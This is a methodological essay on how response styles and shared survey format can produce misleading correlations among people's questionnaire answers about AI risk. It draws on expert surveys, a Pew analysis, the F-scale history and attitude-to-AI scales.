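# Response styles and shared survey method as sources of correlation among forecasts about AI

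## How two answers can correlate without a shared belief

Response styles and shared survey method can make questionnaire answers correlate regardless of what respondents believe about the subject. Psychologists have written about these effects since the 1940s. They matter for forecasts about artificial intelligence because much of what outsiders know about opinion on AI risk comes from questionnaires in which one person answers many similar questions in one sitting. Readers often draw conclusions from the correlations among those answers.

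Suppose 200 people each estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe this century and the probability that engineers lose control of an AI system in the same period. The correlation between the two answers across respondents, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when people who answer above average on the first question tend to answer above average on the second, negative when they tend to answer below average on the second, and close to zero when the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation depends only on how respondents differ from one another, so if all 200 added ten points to both answers, the averages would rise but r would not change. A high r does not mean that any one respondent sees a connection between the two questions.

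Researchers have nonetheless inferred shared beliefs from such correlations. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) had 111 AI experts rate their agreement with nine statements about AI and its dangers, found clusters of correlated answers, and concluded that the experts held two "distinct world views". Correlations in other surveys could be interpreted the same way. In the 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the same participants gave probabilities for disasters from nuclear weapons, biological agents and AI, along with dozens of shorter-run forecasts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey of experts over several rounds), 272 experts rated 24 risks on a single severity scale.

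### Three readings of one correlation

A positive correlation between two answers about AI risk could come from a shared disposition, meaning a real trait or outlook that shapes several beliefs at once. The obvious candidate is general pessimism. A pessimist can expect both loss of control and catastrophe without having inferred the second from the first.

The correlation could also arise because people infer one belief from another. For example, the more likely someone thinks it is that engineers will lose control of AI systems, the more reason they have to give catastrophe a high probability.

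The correlation could also come from common method variance, which is variation caused by the way researchers collected the answers and shared by all the questions they asked in the same way. Spector and Brannick (2010), in *Common Method Issues*, contrast this with variance due to the trait of interest. For example, two respondents might both think loss of control and catastrophe are unlikely but possible, yet one writes 2% and 3% while the other writes 15% and 20%. A sample of such people would show a high correlation between the two answers even though they all held the same opinion.

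The three can operate together, and the boundaries between them are less clear than the definitions suggest. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) includes among the sources of method bias "implicit theories" (respondents' beliefs about what goes with what), the "consistency motif" (the wish to give answers that fit each other) and negative affectivity (a tendency to see oneself and the world in negative terms). Implicit theories look much like belief-to-belief inference, and negative affectivity looks much like a shared disposition. The classification makes sense in organizational psychology, where an employee might rate a manager's charisma and then the manager's effectiveness. The researcher wants to learn about the manager, so the employee's theory that charismatic managers are effective contaminates the ratings. In a survey of forecasters,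 the forecaster's theory is part of the finding because the researcher is studying the forecaster.

Implicit theories and lasting pessimism count as beliefs about AI if the person also holds them when not answering a questionnaire. The consistency motif is harder to classify. A respondent who has just written 30% for loss of control may raise the next figure to avoid looking foolish. If the higher figure is still their opinion a week later, they made an inference; otherwise, the questionnaire produced the connection between the two answers.

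### Habits of answering

A response style is a person's habit of using an answer scale in a certain way, whatever the question is about. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define eight. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. An acquiescent respondent agrees that advanced AI is dangerous and, a page later, that people exaggerate the danger. Disacquiescence is the tendency to disagree. Extreme responding is the tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale, and midpoint responding is the tendency to choose the middle.

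According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, acquiescence, disacquiescence and midpoint responding strengthen correlations, while extreme responding weakens them. The claim about extreme responding seems too simple, because it can also strengthen them. Suppose most people lean towards worry on two five-point questions. Respondents who favour the ends of the scale answer 5 and 5, while others who are equally worried answer 4 and 4, which pushes the correlation up. If most people lean towards worry on the first question and away from it on the second, the same habit produces 5 and 1 rather than 4 and 2, which pushes the correlation down. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, cite a supporting study of consumer attitudes, in which response styles biased the correlations upward or downward, depending on how the styles themselves correlated.

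People differ in number use, the way they turn a feeling such as "very unlikely" into a figure, and this is the only difference between the 2% and 15% respondents above. Some give a focal answer, a round number such as 0%, 50% or 100% in place of a more exact probability. *An interpretation of focal point responses as nonadditive beliefs* (2014) treats answers of 0 and 100 as more doubtful than answers of 50, since nobody can be completely certain about an uncertain future event. Rounding is a milder form of this habit. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) found that answers in the US Health and Retirement Study clustered at multiples of 10 and 5, and that about half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in its centre. The other half matter more for small risks, because a person who rounds everything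 to the nearest ten cannot write 2% and has to answer either 0%, which denies the risk, or 10%.

These habits last, so persistence alone can't distinguish them from a worldview. Giustinelli and colleagues (2022) describe each respondent's rounding pattern as quite stable from one wave of the survey to the next, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite work in which four response styles were stable over a year and acquiescence over four years. A habit's persistence doesn't show how much it distorts the results, however. *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* models six probabilities from the same US survey and finds lasting differences in people's tendency to answer 50%, yet allowing for these habits hardly changes the estimated distribution of what people believe. Correlations between questions could still be more sensitive to these habits than the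 distribution of beliefs on each question.

### The measurement model

Splitting each answer into the respondent's belief, the effect of the method, and noise makes it possible to calculate how much correlation a habit can create. With every part on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, an answer is the belief times a number called its loading, plus the method effect times its own loading, plus the remaining noise. The square of a loading is the share of the answer's variance due to that part.

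Assume further that beliefs are unrelated to method effects and that noise is unrelated to everything. The correlation between two answers then has just two terms:

observed r = (belief loading of answer 1 × belief loading of answer 2 × true correlation between the beliefs) + (method loading of answer 1 × method loading of answer 2 × correlation between the methods)

Podsakoff and colleagues use this formula in their 2003 review, with the square roots of variance shares as loadings. If both answers have a belief loading of 0.7 and a method loading of 0.4, belief accounts for 49% of the variance in each answer, method for 16% and noise for the remaining 35%. When both questions use the same method, the correlation between the methods is 1, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 whatever the beliefs are. That term is zero if the methods are unrelated.

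| True correlation between the beliefs | Observed r, one shared method | Observed r, two unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Two unrelated beliefs show a correlation of 0.16. A true correlation of −0.5 nearly disappears, and one of −0.33 disappears completely, so a shared method can hide a real negative correlation as well as create a false positive one. A true correlation of 0.5 comes out as 0.41, because noise lowers it by more than the shared method raises it. With these loadings, the two effects cancel at a true correlation of about 0.31, and the observed correlation is too high below that point and too low above it. Lance et al., reviewing organizational research in 2010, found that the two effects almost offset each other in practice. Using average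 loadings for attitude questions instead of the round figures here, Podsakoff and colleagues get an observed correlation of 0.23 when the true correlation is 0 and 0.52 when it is 1.

The claim that "shared method inflates correlations" is therefore ambiguous. In the fifth row of the table, the correlation is 0.25 with two unrelated methods and 0.41 with a shared method, but 0.41 is still below the true correlation. A critic may be right that a shared method raised a correlation among AI forecasts, even if a defender is also right that it remains below the true correlation.

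A more serious problem is that the observed correlation between answers is not enough to work out the correlation between beliefs. Suppose a survey finds r = 0.40 between two AI risk questions, and assume that both belief loadings are 0.7. If method has no effect, the true correlation between the beliefs is 0.82. If both method loadings are 0.4, it is 0.49. If they are 0.63, it is about zero, and the observed correlation is an artefact of method. The survey result is consistent with all three cases, and a larger sample would only estimate the 0.40 more precisely. To distinguish between them, a researcher has to ask about the beliefs in more than one way. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a design based on this idea, in which each of several traits is measured by several methods.

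The model also cannot distinguish between the other two readings, a shared disposition and inference from one belief to another. Both can contribute to the "true correlation", so a researcher who removed all method effects would still not know which one produced it. The model also assumes that beliefs are unrelated to method effects, which may be false. If people who fear AI also tend to favour large numbers, the two terms separate less cleanly.

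### From pairs of answers to an apparent worldview

Nine questions make 36 pairs, and principal component analysis is the usual way to summarise that many correlations. It finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variance, then the next best sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the nine beliefs are unrelated but the answers share one method, with the same loadings as before, all 36 observed correlations equal 0.16.

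*A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) gives the eigenvalues for the case where all correlations are equal. A component's eigenvalue measures how much variance it captures. With nine questions and a correlation of 0.16 between each pair, the first component has an eigenvalue of (9 − 1) × 0.16 + 1 = 2.28, and each of the other eight has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The eigenvalues add up to the number of questions, so the first component captures 2.28 / 9, or about 25% of the variance, and each of the others captures about 9%. The *Tutorial on principal component analysis, with applications in R* (2021) applies a common rule of thumb that keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1, which here would keep only the first.

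That component also weights all nine questions equally, so a person's score on it is in effect the sum of their answers. The imagined survey contains no general "concern about AI", but an analyst might give the component that name after seeing one dominant dimension on which every AI risk question counts the same way. The score correlates at 0.79 with the respondents' habit of answering, although each single answer correlates with the habit at only 0.4, because noise and unrelated beliefs partly cancel in a sum while the effects of the habit add up. A longer questionnaire makes this worse, and with 24 questions and the same loadings the correlation would be 0.91.

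The size of the first component is some evidence about whether the beliefs are really connected. If the nine beliefs truly correlated at 0.5, the first component would account for about 47% of the variance. A component that large would require either real connections among the beliefs or method loadings well above 0.4, but a component of 25% can arise without either.

### Concern about AI and concern about driving

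One survey analysis shows how hard the readings are to tell apart in real data. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analyzed the answers of 5,255 US adults to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six questions asked about concern over particular harms from AI (biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate content, loss of human connection and loss of jobs), all on the same five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned. Three more, with three answer options each, covered excitement or concern about AI in general, trust in AI for important decisions, and regulation. The researchers sorted respondents into four classes by their patterns of answers. The classes most concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as worse local problems. Rafe and colleagues take this as evidence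 for the cultural theory of risk, which holds that a person's worldview, a shared disposition in the terms used above, shapes their fears across many domains.

The six questions on the common scale are associated with each other at 0.33 to 0.45, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and with the other three questions at only 0.09 to 0.27. Either common method variance or subject matter would produce this pattern, since six questions about specific harms are closer to each other than to a question about regulation. The general evidence on shared formats is also mixed. In their 2023 review, Podsakoff and colleagues report that neither of two studies found stronger relationships between measures with the same scale format, though in one study a particular relationship was 39% larger when both scales had the same number of points.

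The "Moderate Skeptics" class mostly chose "somewhat concerned" on all six questions, the "Concerned Pragmatists" mostly chose "very concerned", and the "Extreme Alarm" class, 29% of the population, chose "extremely concerned" with probabilities between 0.74 and 0.94. Three of the four supposed outlooks thus correspond to three columns of the answer grid. Many people may find impersonation and job loss equally worrying, or many may choose the same column regardless of the question. The statistical model assumes that answers within a class are unrelated, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated that assumption. Rafe and colleagues connect the violations with shared response formats and recommend models that allow for them, but they did not estimate response styles.

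The classes probably reflect some real belief, not just survey method, because they also differ on questions with other formats. In the Extreme Alarm class, 79% distrust AI for important decisions, compared with 46% of the Moderate Skeptics, and ticking the same column six times does not explain that gap.

The step from AI to driving is weaker. On a scale where 1 means a major problem and 3 means no problem, the Extreme Alarm class rated phone use while driving at 1.19, the Concerned Pragmatists at 1.20 and the Moderate Skeptics at 1.39. If some respondents simply preferred strong labels, their answers would differ in this way even if no worldview linked them. On the one question about both AI and driving, which asked whether AI or humans drive better, the Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers most, ahead of the Extreme Alarm class. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to trust in AI rather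 than concern about it, but by their own figures the Moderate Skeptics distrust AI less than both of the more worried classes do, so the explanation does not work as it stands.

### What people bring and what the questionnaire assigns

Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas distinguish sources of response styles in the respondent from sources in the survey instrument. Correlations among forecasts call for a similar distinction between the styles people bring with them and the question frames a researcher assigns. A question frame is the form in which a researcher asks about a given matter, such as asking for the probability of an event by a given year, or for the year by which its probability reaches a given level.

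A frame creates correlation when it differs between respondents but stays the same for each respondent across questions. If everyone gets the same frame and it moves all their answers equally, the correlation doesn't change, just as it didn't when all 200 people added ten points. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, varied the frame between respondents by giving each one either fixed-date or fixed-probability questions. Suppose that in a similar survey, with answers from both frames converted to a common measure, half the sample gets a frame that raises the answers to two unrelated questions by 0.8 of a standard deviation. The two questions then correlate at about 0.14 in the pooled data, but at zero within either half. Because the researcher knows who got which frame, they can remove this effect by computing the correlation separately in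 each group.

Researchers have no record of each respondent's response style, so they have to look for it indirectly. They can include reverse-keyed items, which are statements worded so that agreement shows the opposite view from the other statements on the same scale. A respondent who agrees with both kinds shows acquiescence. Researchers can also add a marker question, which has the same format as the other questions but is unrelated to the survey's subject. If people who give high probabilities of an AI catastrophe also give high probabilities that a coin will land heads at least six times in ten, a likely reason is how they use numbers. The marker should not concern a misfortune, because a true pessimist would rate that as likely too, and researchers would mistake the pessimism for a habit of giving high numbers.

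Controlling for response styles can nearly eliminate one correlation while only weakening another. In an example that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas take from consumer research, health consciousness correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, without a good theoretical reason, and at 0.40 with concern for quality, where there was such a reason. After controls for response styles, the first correlation fell to 0.02 and the second to 0.20.

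## Agree-disagree statements: a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts

Field found two clusters of belief among AI experts, based on their answers to nine statements with the same five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, could easily affect answers in this format. But some of the statements express worry about AI and others dismiss that worry, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the clustering comes from acquiescence.

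### Nine statements and two clusters

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the people emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in a Cambridge fellowship programme. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Field published the results in January 2025, so they are limited evidence of expert opinion since then.

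The statements came from 42 interviews in which the researcher Vael Gates presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the experts' objections, then turned the nine most common into statements. Two of the nine mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

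| Statement, shortened | Agreement suggests | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too distant to worry about | less worry | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| 2. Some AIs may deserve moral concern | unclear | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| 3. Today's methods can lead to AGI | unclear | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools with no goals of their own | less worry | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 |
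| 5. People overstate catastrophic risks | less worry | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| 6. We can always switch off a misbehaving AI | less worry | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | more worry | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 8. Safety work slows progress | less worry | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | more worry | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |

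Field's "AI as controllable tool" cluster is based on statements 4, 5 and 6, and the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster on statements 7 and 9. Agreeing with any statement in a cluster supports the same view. A respondent who agrees out of habit will score high on 4, 5 and 6 whatever they think of AI, so acquiescence would also create positive correlations within each cluster.

A habit of agreeing would not create two clusters on its own, because a respondent with that habit would also agree with 7 and 9, and all five statements would correlate positively. Someone who really sees AI as a controllable tool would agree with 4, 5 and 6 and disagree with 7 and 9. Therefore, only pairs of statements from different clusters can distinguish belief from habit.

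### Separating belief from the habit of agreeing

Assume that belief has the same loading on every statement and that acquiescence does too. Let c be the correlation that belief creates between two statements leaning the same way, and a the correlation that acquiescence creates between any two statements. When two statements lean in opposite ways, belief contributes −c, because people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Acquiescence still contributes +a, because a habitual agreer accepts both. So:

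same-direction r = c + a

opposite-direction r = −c + a

Adding the two equations cancels c, so a is half the sum of the two correlations, and c is half their difference. In the measurement model, a is the share of each answer's variance that comes from acquiescence.

| Belief part (c) | Acquiescence part (a) | Same-direction pairs | Opposite-direction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
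| 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.07 |
| 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The same-direction correlations are identical in all three cases, although belief explains everything in the first row and nothing in the last.

Field's network figure of the clusters has a line between two statements only if their correlation is statistically significant and at least 0.25 in size. In the middle row, such a figure would show lines within each cluster and none between them. This would look like two separate groups of beliefs, even though respondents differed along a single dimension from "tool" to "agent". A missing line could mean a correlation of −0.2 or +0.2, and the test depends on which it is.

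The direct test on the clusters requires the ten correlations among statements 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, but Field's paper prints none of them. Its appendix gives 15 of the 36 correlations, all involving statement 1 or statement 2. For the other plots, it refers readers to a GitHub repository without giving an address. The test therefore cannot be run until the full matrix is available.

The printed correlations allow an indirect test for acquiescence. Statement 1, that AGI is too distant to worry about, correlates at 0.22, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.30 (average 0.27) with statements 4, 5, 6 and 8, which lean the same way, and at −0.29 and −0.24 (average about −0.27) with statements 7 and 9, which lean the opposite way. Half the sum of the two averages is zero to two decimal places, so these pairs show no sign of acquiescence.

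The p-values beside the correlations imply that only about 80 people answered these questions. If the unprinted correlations are about as strong as the printed ones, the estimate of a has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. Acquiescence could therefore account for several per cent of the variance in each answer without being detected here, but the 16% used as an illustration earlier looks too high for this sample.

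The result for statement 2, that some AIs may deserve moral concern, is less reassuring. If agreement with it counts as leaning towards the agent view, its average correlation is 0.22 with the two statements on the same side (7 and 9) and −0.09 with the five on the other (1, 4, 5, 6 and 8). The mean of these two averages is about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of zero. It is also debatable whether agreement should count as leaning towards the agent view, since a person can care about the welfare of AIs without fearing them.

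Averaging the two estimates gives about 0.03 and also helps with a weakness of the test, which assumes that sceptics and worriers are equally prone to agree. If sceptics agree more readily, the estimate from statement 1 is too high, because all its same-direction partners are sceptical statements. The estimate from statement 2 is then too low, because its same-direction partners are all worried statements. Averaging removes much of this error.

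### Double agreement, group differences and other formats

One pair of percentages looks like evidence of acquiescence. 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100). If the two answers were unrelated, about 33% would have agreed with both. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% agreed both that AGI is too distant to worry about and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

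Both combinations of views are consistent. Someone who hears colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but thinks 2% is closer, can say both that people overstate the risk and that researchers should work on it. Someone who expects no AGI for a century can still worry about autonomous weapons, which one of Field's respondents named among the slow harms that people overlook.

Double agreement is better evidence of a habit of agreeing when the statements are true opposites. *Double Agreement with Reversed Items* analyzed such pairs on a version of the Dogmatism Scale, a questionnaire about closed-mindedness. On average, double agreement made people's answers inconsistent by about one answer category. A habit of agreeing explained this better than a wish to give socially desirable answers, and it carried over to some extent to attitude statements unrelated to the scale. Field's survey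 contains no such pairs, so all of its 20% could hold a coherent middle position.

The differences between professional groups are hard to explain by acquiescence. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. On the statement that researchers should be concerned, safety researchers averaged 4.71 and academics 3.95. If safety researchers were just less inclined to agree with statements, they would have scored lower than academics on both.

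The safety researchers' nine means are all exact sevenths, however, so probably only seven people answered, most of them from the same fellowship. Their answers are far from everyone else's, which also affects the correlations. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, these seven people add about 0.14 to the correlation between statements 5 and 6. Their views are presumably sincere, so this is not a method effect. But a survey that reached fewer safety researchers would have found looser clusters among the same academics and engineers.

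Answers to questions in other formats are also consistent with the clusters. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, with four options from "as fast as possible" to "never". Respondents who chose "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always switch AIs off, while those who chose "never", about 7% of the sample, averaged 1.8. The timing question did not ask respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, so it is not obvious how acquiescence could create this gap.

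Field also asked how familiar respondents were with technical terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). People who tend to give positive answers would both claim to know the term and agree with the statement, which would push the correlation up. Acquiescence, if it played any part, therefore made this link look weaker than it is. Another term was scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

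These links are inconsistent, though. Agreement that AGI is too distant to worry about correlated at only 0.09 with preferred timing of AGI and −0.14 with familiarity with instrumental convergence, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Sceptical beliefs about risk seem to correlate more strongly with each other than with answers in other formats. Acquiescence would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in subject matter, because how soon someone wants AGI differs from how soon they expect it.

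Each respondent read one of four texts about AI, ranging from a mainstream news article to a dramatic scenario of the near future, and then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, which Field also takes as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". But response styles last far longer than the few minutes it takes to read an excerpt, so a habitual agreer would also give much the same answers before and after reading. The result therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

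### Why people agree

Psychologists have proposed several reasons for acquiescence, which lead to different expectations about AI experts. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, describes it as a tendency that appears when people are uncertain, rather than a reflex. Respondents with a clear view give it, and those without one are more likely to agree with whatever the statement says.

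On this account, specialists should acquiesce little on subjects they know well, but Field's statements go beyond what most of the respondents had studied. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Statement 7, that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, nearly summarizes that idea, and 51% agreed with it. Some who agreed may have reached the idea on their own or recognized it without knowing its name. Others may have found it plausible and had no particular reason to object.

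People may also acquiesce because agreeing takes less thought than looking for a reason to disagree. *Understanding Acquiescence Bias* (Han, Mikhailova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35,589 US residents, who rated service providers in five industries from 1 to 10 and then completed an attention check that required them to select a particular answer. The roughly 8% who failed the check had nearly three times the odds of giving above-average ratings, compared with those who passed. The researchers count above-average ratings as acquiescence, which is a weak measure because some customers really are more satisfied.

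The attention check gives better evidence. Han and colleagues randomly assigned the answer that respondents were told to select, so satisfaction cannot explain any difference between the versions. Of the respondents told to select 1, 9.3% failed, compared with 6.8% of those told to select 10. Careless respondents apparently favoured the positive end of the scale, so some of them passed by accident when the required answer was 10. This small effect is evidence of a preference for positive answers regardless of content.

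Other explanations involve lasting traits and social norms. Han and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people acquiesce more in cultures that value harmony and respect for authority, and that people with more education usually acquiesce less. The result for education suggests that machine learning researchers should acquiesce less than the public, though more recent evidence complicates that finding.

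### A scale with every statement pointing one way

The best-known questionnaire that acquiescence may have distorted is the F-scale, which Theodor Adorno and colleagues described in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) as a measure of sympathy with fascism. Respondents rated statements such as one praising obedience and respect for authority as the most important virtues for children. Agreement always counted towards authoritarianism, so a convinced authoritarian and a person who agreed with any confident generalization could get the same high score.

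All the statements in the F-scale leaned the same way, so researchers could observe only c + a for each pair. Without a statement leaning the other way, they had no second equation to separate c from a, however much data they collected. The statements might have correlated because authoritarian beliefs go together, or because some people are more likely than others to agree with any statement.

The problem also affected correlations between the F-scale and other questionnaires. According to *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a 1956 report from the Educational Testing Service, F-scale scores correlated with ethnocentrism, misanthropy, rigidity, dogmatism, xenophobia and suggestibility, among other things. The report warns that acquiescence may have contributed more to these correlations than the content of the statements did. If agreement raises the score on two questionnaires,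 people who habitually agree will score high on both, and the two traits will seem related.

*Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* explains why these scales were especially vulnerable to response bias. Their statements were ambiguous and all scored in one direction, and interpreting the scales depended heavily on what the statements said. The article concludes that response bias was a major factor in authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, a widely used personality inventory. Self-report questionnaires are therefore not equally affected, and the F-scale is close to a worst case. Field's survey avoids the F-scale's main defect by including statements on both sides, but the defect remains within the clusters, as in the tool cluster, where all three statements point the same way.

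### Opposite versions of the same claim

More recently, Hill and Roberts measured acquiescence directly in six surveys in the United States and China, reported in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025). The surveys contained 53 questions about conspiracy theories, rumours and political facts. For each question, Hill and Roberts randomly assigned respondents to see either the original claim, for example that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, or its negation.

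Without acquiescence, the share who accept the original claim should equal the share who reject its negation. On all but one of the 53 questions, the original version gave the higher estimate of belief. The gap was sometimes very large. When Hill and Roberts asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, 64% endorsed the original claim, but only 22% rejected its negation. Some negations were not exact opposites, but the pattern held for the 35 questions where they clearly were.

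Acquiescence can also distort a correlation. In the same study, respondents were more likely to believe false headlines that suited their politics, but for the most prominent of these headlines the link was 45% weaker with the negated wording. People with strong political views acquiesced more, especially on claims that suited them, so the original wording exaggerated the link between ideology and belief. If the bias is equally strong in both versions, as Hill and Roberts assume, the correct value for the link is halfway between the two results, and the original wording overstated it by about 29%.

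The 2023 article found more acquiescence among less educated respondents, in line with research going back to *The American Voter* (1960), which attributed the apparent authoritarianism of less educated Americans to their readiness to agree. The 2025 correction reversed this result. A survey company had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 people with missing data, and once this was fixed, the more educated respondents acquiesced more.

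That link with education does not seem to hold in better samples. If it did, it would be a problem for a survey of people with advanced degrees. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a repeat of the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from the original online platform and 3,036 from a panel with higher-quality responses. The average gap between the two versions was about 12 percentage points on the original platform, compared with 15 in the 2020 data. On the better panel it was only 5, and education made no difference. The researchers concluded that the link with education came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably lied about having postgraduate degrees.

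These gaps measure average acquiescence, whereas a correlation depends on how much people differ in it. In a simple model of true-or-false statements, a share q of respondents agree with everything, while the rest answer sincerely and are evenly split on each statement. The gap between the original and negated versions is then q, and two statements on unrelated subjects correlate at q / (1 + q). A gap of 15 points gives a correlation of 0.13, and a gap of 5 points gives 0.05. If everyone instead had the same small chance of agreeing by default on each statement, the gaps would be just as large but the correlation would be zero, so 0.13 and 0.05 are best read as high estimates.

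Field recruited participants mainly through published papers and professional contacts, so the better panel is probably the closer comparison. An acquiescence contribution of 0.05 would also be consistent with the indirect estimate of about 0.03 from statements 1 and 2. The remaining 0.22 of the same-direction correlation of 0.27 would then come from belief or from something else that makes people agree with one side and disagree with the other.

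## Reverse-keyed items in questionnaires on attitudes to AI

Field's survey had statements on both sides of the argument about AI risk. Many questionnaire designers include such reverse-keyed items on purpose, and reverse their scores before adding up a person's answers. Two teams did this with questionnaires about AI. One found a single attitude running from aversion to enthusiasm, while the other found two attitudes, one positive and one negative. Both questionnaires ask about AI in general, not about forecasts, but answers to a survey that mixed hopeful and fearful forecasts could also split into a positive and a negative group.

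### One attitude or two

The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 positive and 8 negative statements. In *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2020) selected them from 32 candidates using the answers of 100 people. The positive statements include "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence". The negative ones include "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people".

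*The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022) reports a test of the scale on 304 UK adults. A model with two factors (unobserved dimensions that would explain why groups of answers correlate) fitted the answers much better than a model with one. With the negative statements reverse-scored, so that a high score always meant a favourable view of AI, scores on the positive and negative statements correlated at 0.40. The two factors, which exclude noise, correlated at about 0.49.

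In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) designed the ATTARI-12 to measure one attitude. It has two positive and two negative statements each on what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they behave towards it. In a sample of 490 US online workers, a one-factor model scored 0.85 on a common index of fit, where values above 0.95 count as good. Adding factors for thoughts and feelings raised the fit only to 0.89, but adding a factor for the six negative statements raised it to 0.98. The general attitude accounted for 79% of the statements' shared variance and the factor for negative statements for 21%, so Stein and colleagues concluded that the scale essentially measures one thing.

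The 21% figure understates the wording factor, because that factor affects only half of the statements. The published loadings imply that it accounts for about 42% of the common variance among the six negative statements. They also imply that the positive and negative halves of the ATTARI-12 correlate at about 0.76 once noise is excluded, compared with 0.49 for the GAAIS, so the two questionnaires differ in degree. Nearly the same correlations can be described as one attitude plus a wording effect or as two closely related attitudes, and good fit can't show which description is right.

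The ATTARI-12 was designed to avoid a split between positive and negative items, but later studies still found one positive and one negative factor in its Chinese version (*Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, 2026) and its Japanese version (*Adaptation of the Japanese Version of the 12-Item Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the Chinese data, factors for thoughts, feelings and behaviour correlated above 0.98, so whether a statement was positive or negative mattered far more than which of the three it covered.

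The GAAIS has also kept its two factors. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Arees, Guntín and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.48 between them among 644 people in Spain. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.35 between the two scores among 704 people at Hungarian universities. Neither score was reversed, and reversing one would make the correlation 0.35. A ten-statement version still has two subscales. Schepman and Rodway (2026) checked it on a new representative UK sample of 500 in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*.

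### How reversal cancels acquiescence in a total

Suppose a respondent's attitude to AI moves each answer t points from the middle of a five-point scale, and a habit of agreeing adds s points to every answer. Researchers reverse the answer to a negative statement by subtracting it from 6, so 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2.

positive statement: 3 + t + s

negative statement: 3 − t + s, which becomes 6 − (3 − t + s) = 3 + t − s after reversal

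sum of the two: 6 + 2t

A habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content raises the score on positively worded items by as much as it lowers the score on reverse-keyed items, so the two effects cancel in the total when there are equal numbers of each. On the ATTARI-12, where a 4 on a reverse-keyed item counts as a 2, a person with no opinion about AI who answers 4 to everything gets 6 × 4 + 6 × 2 = 36, the same as someone who answers 3 throughout.

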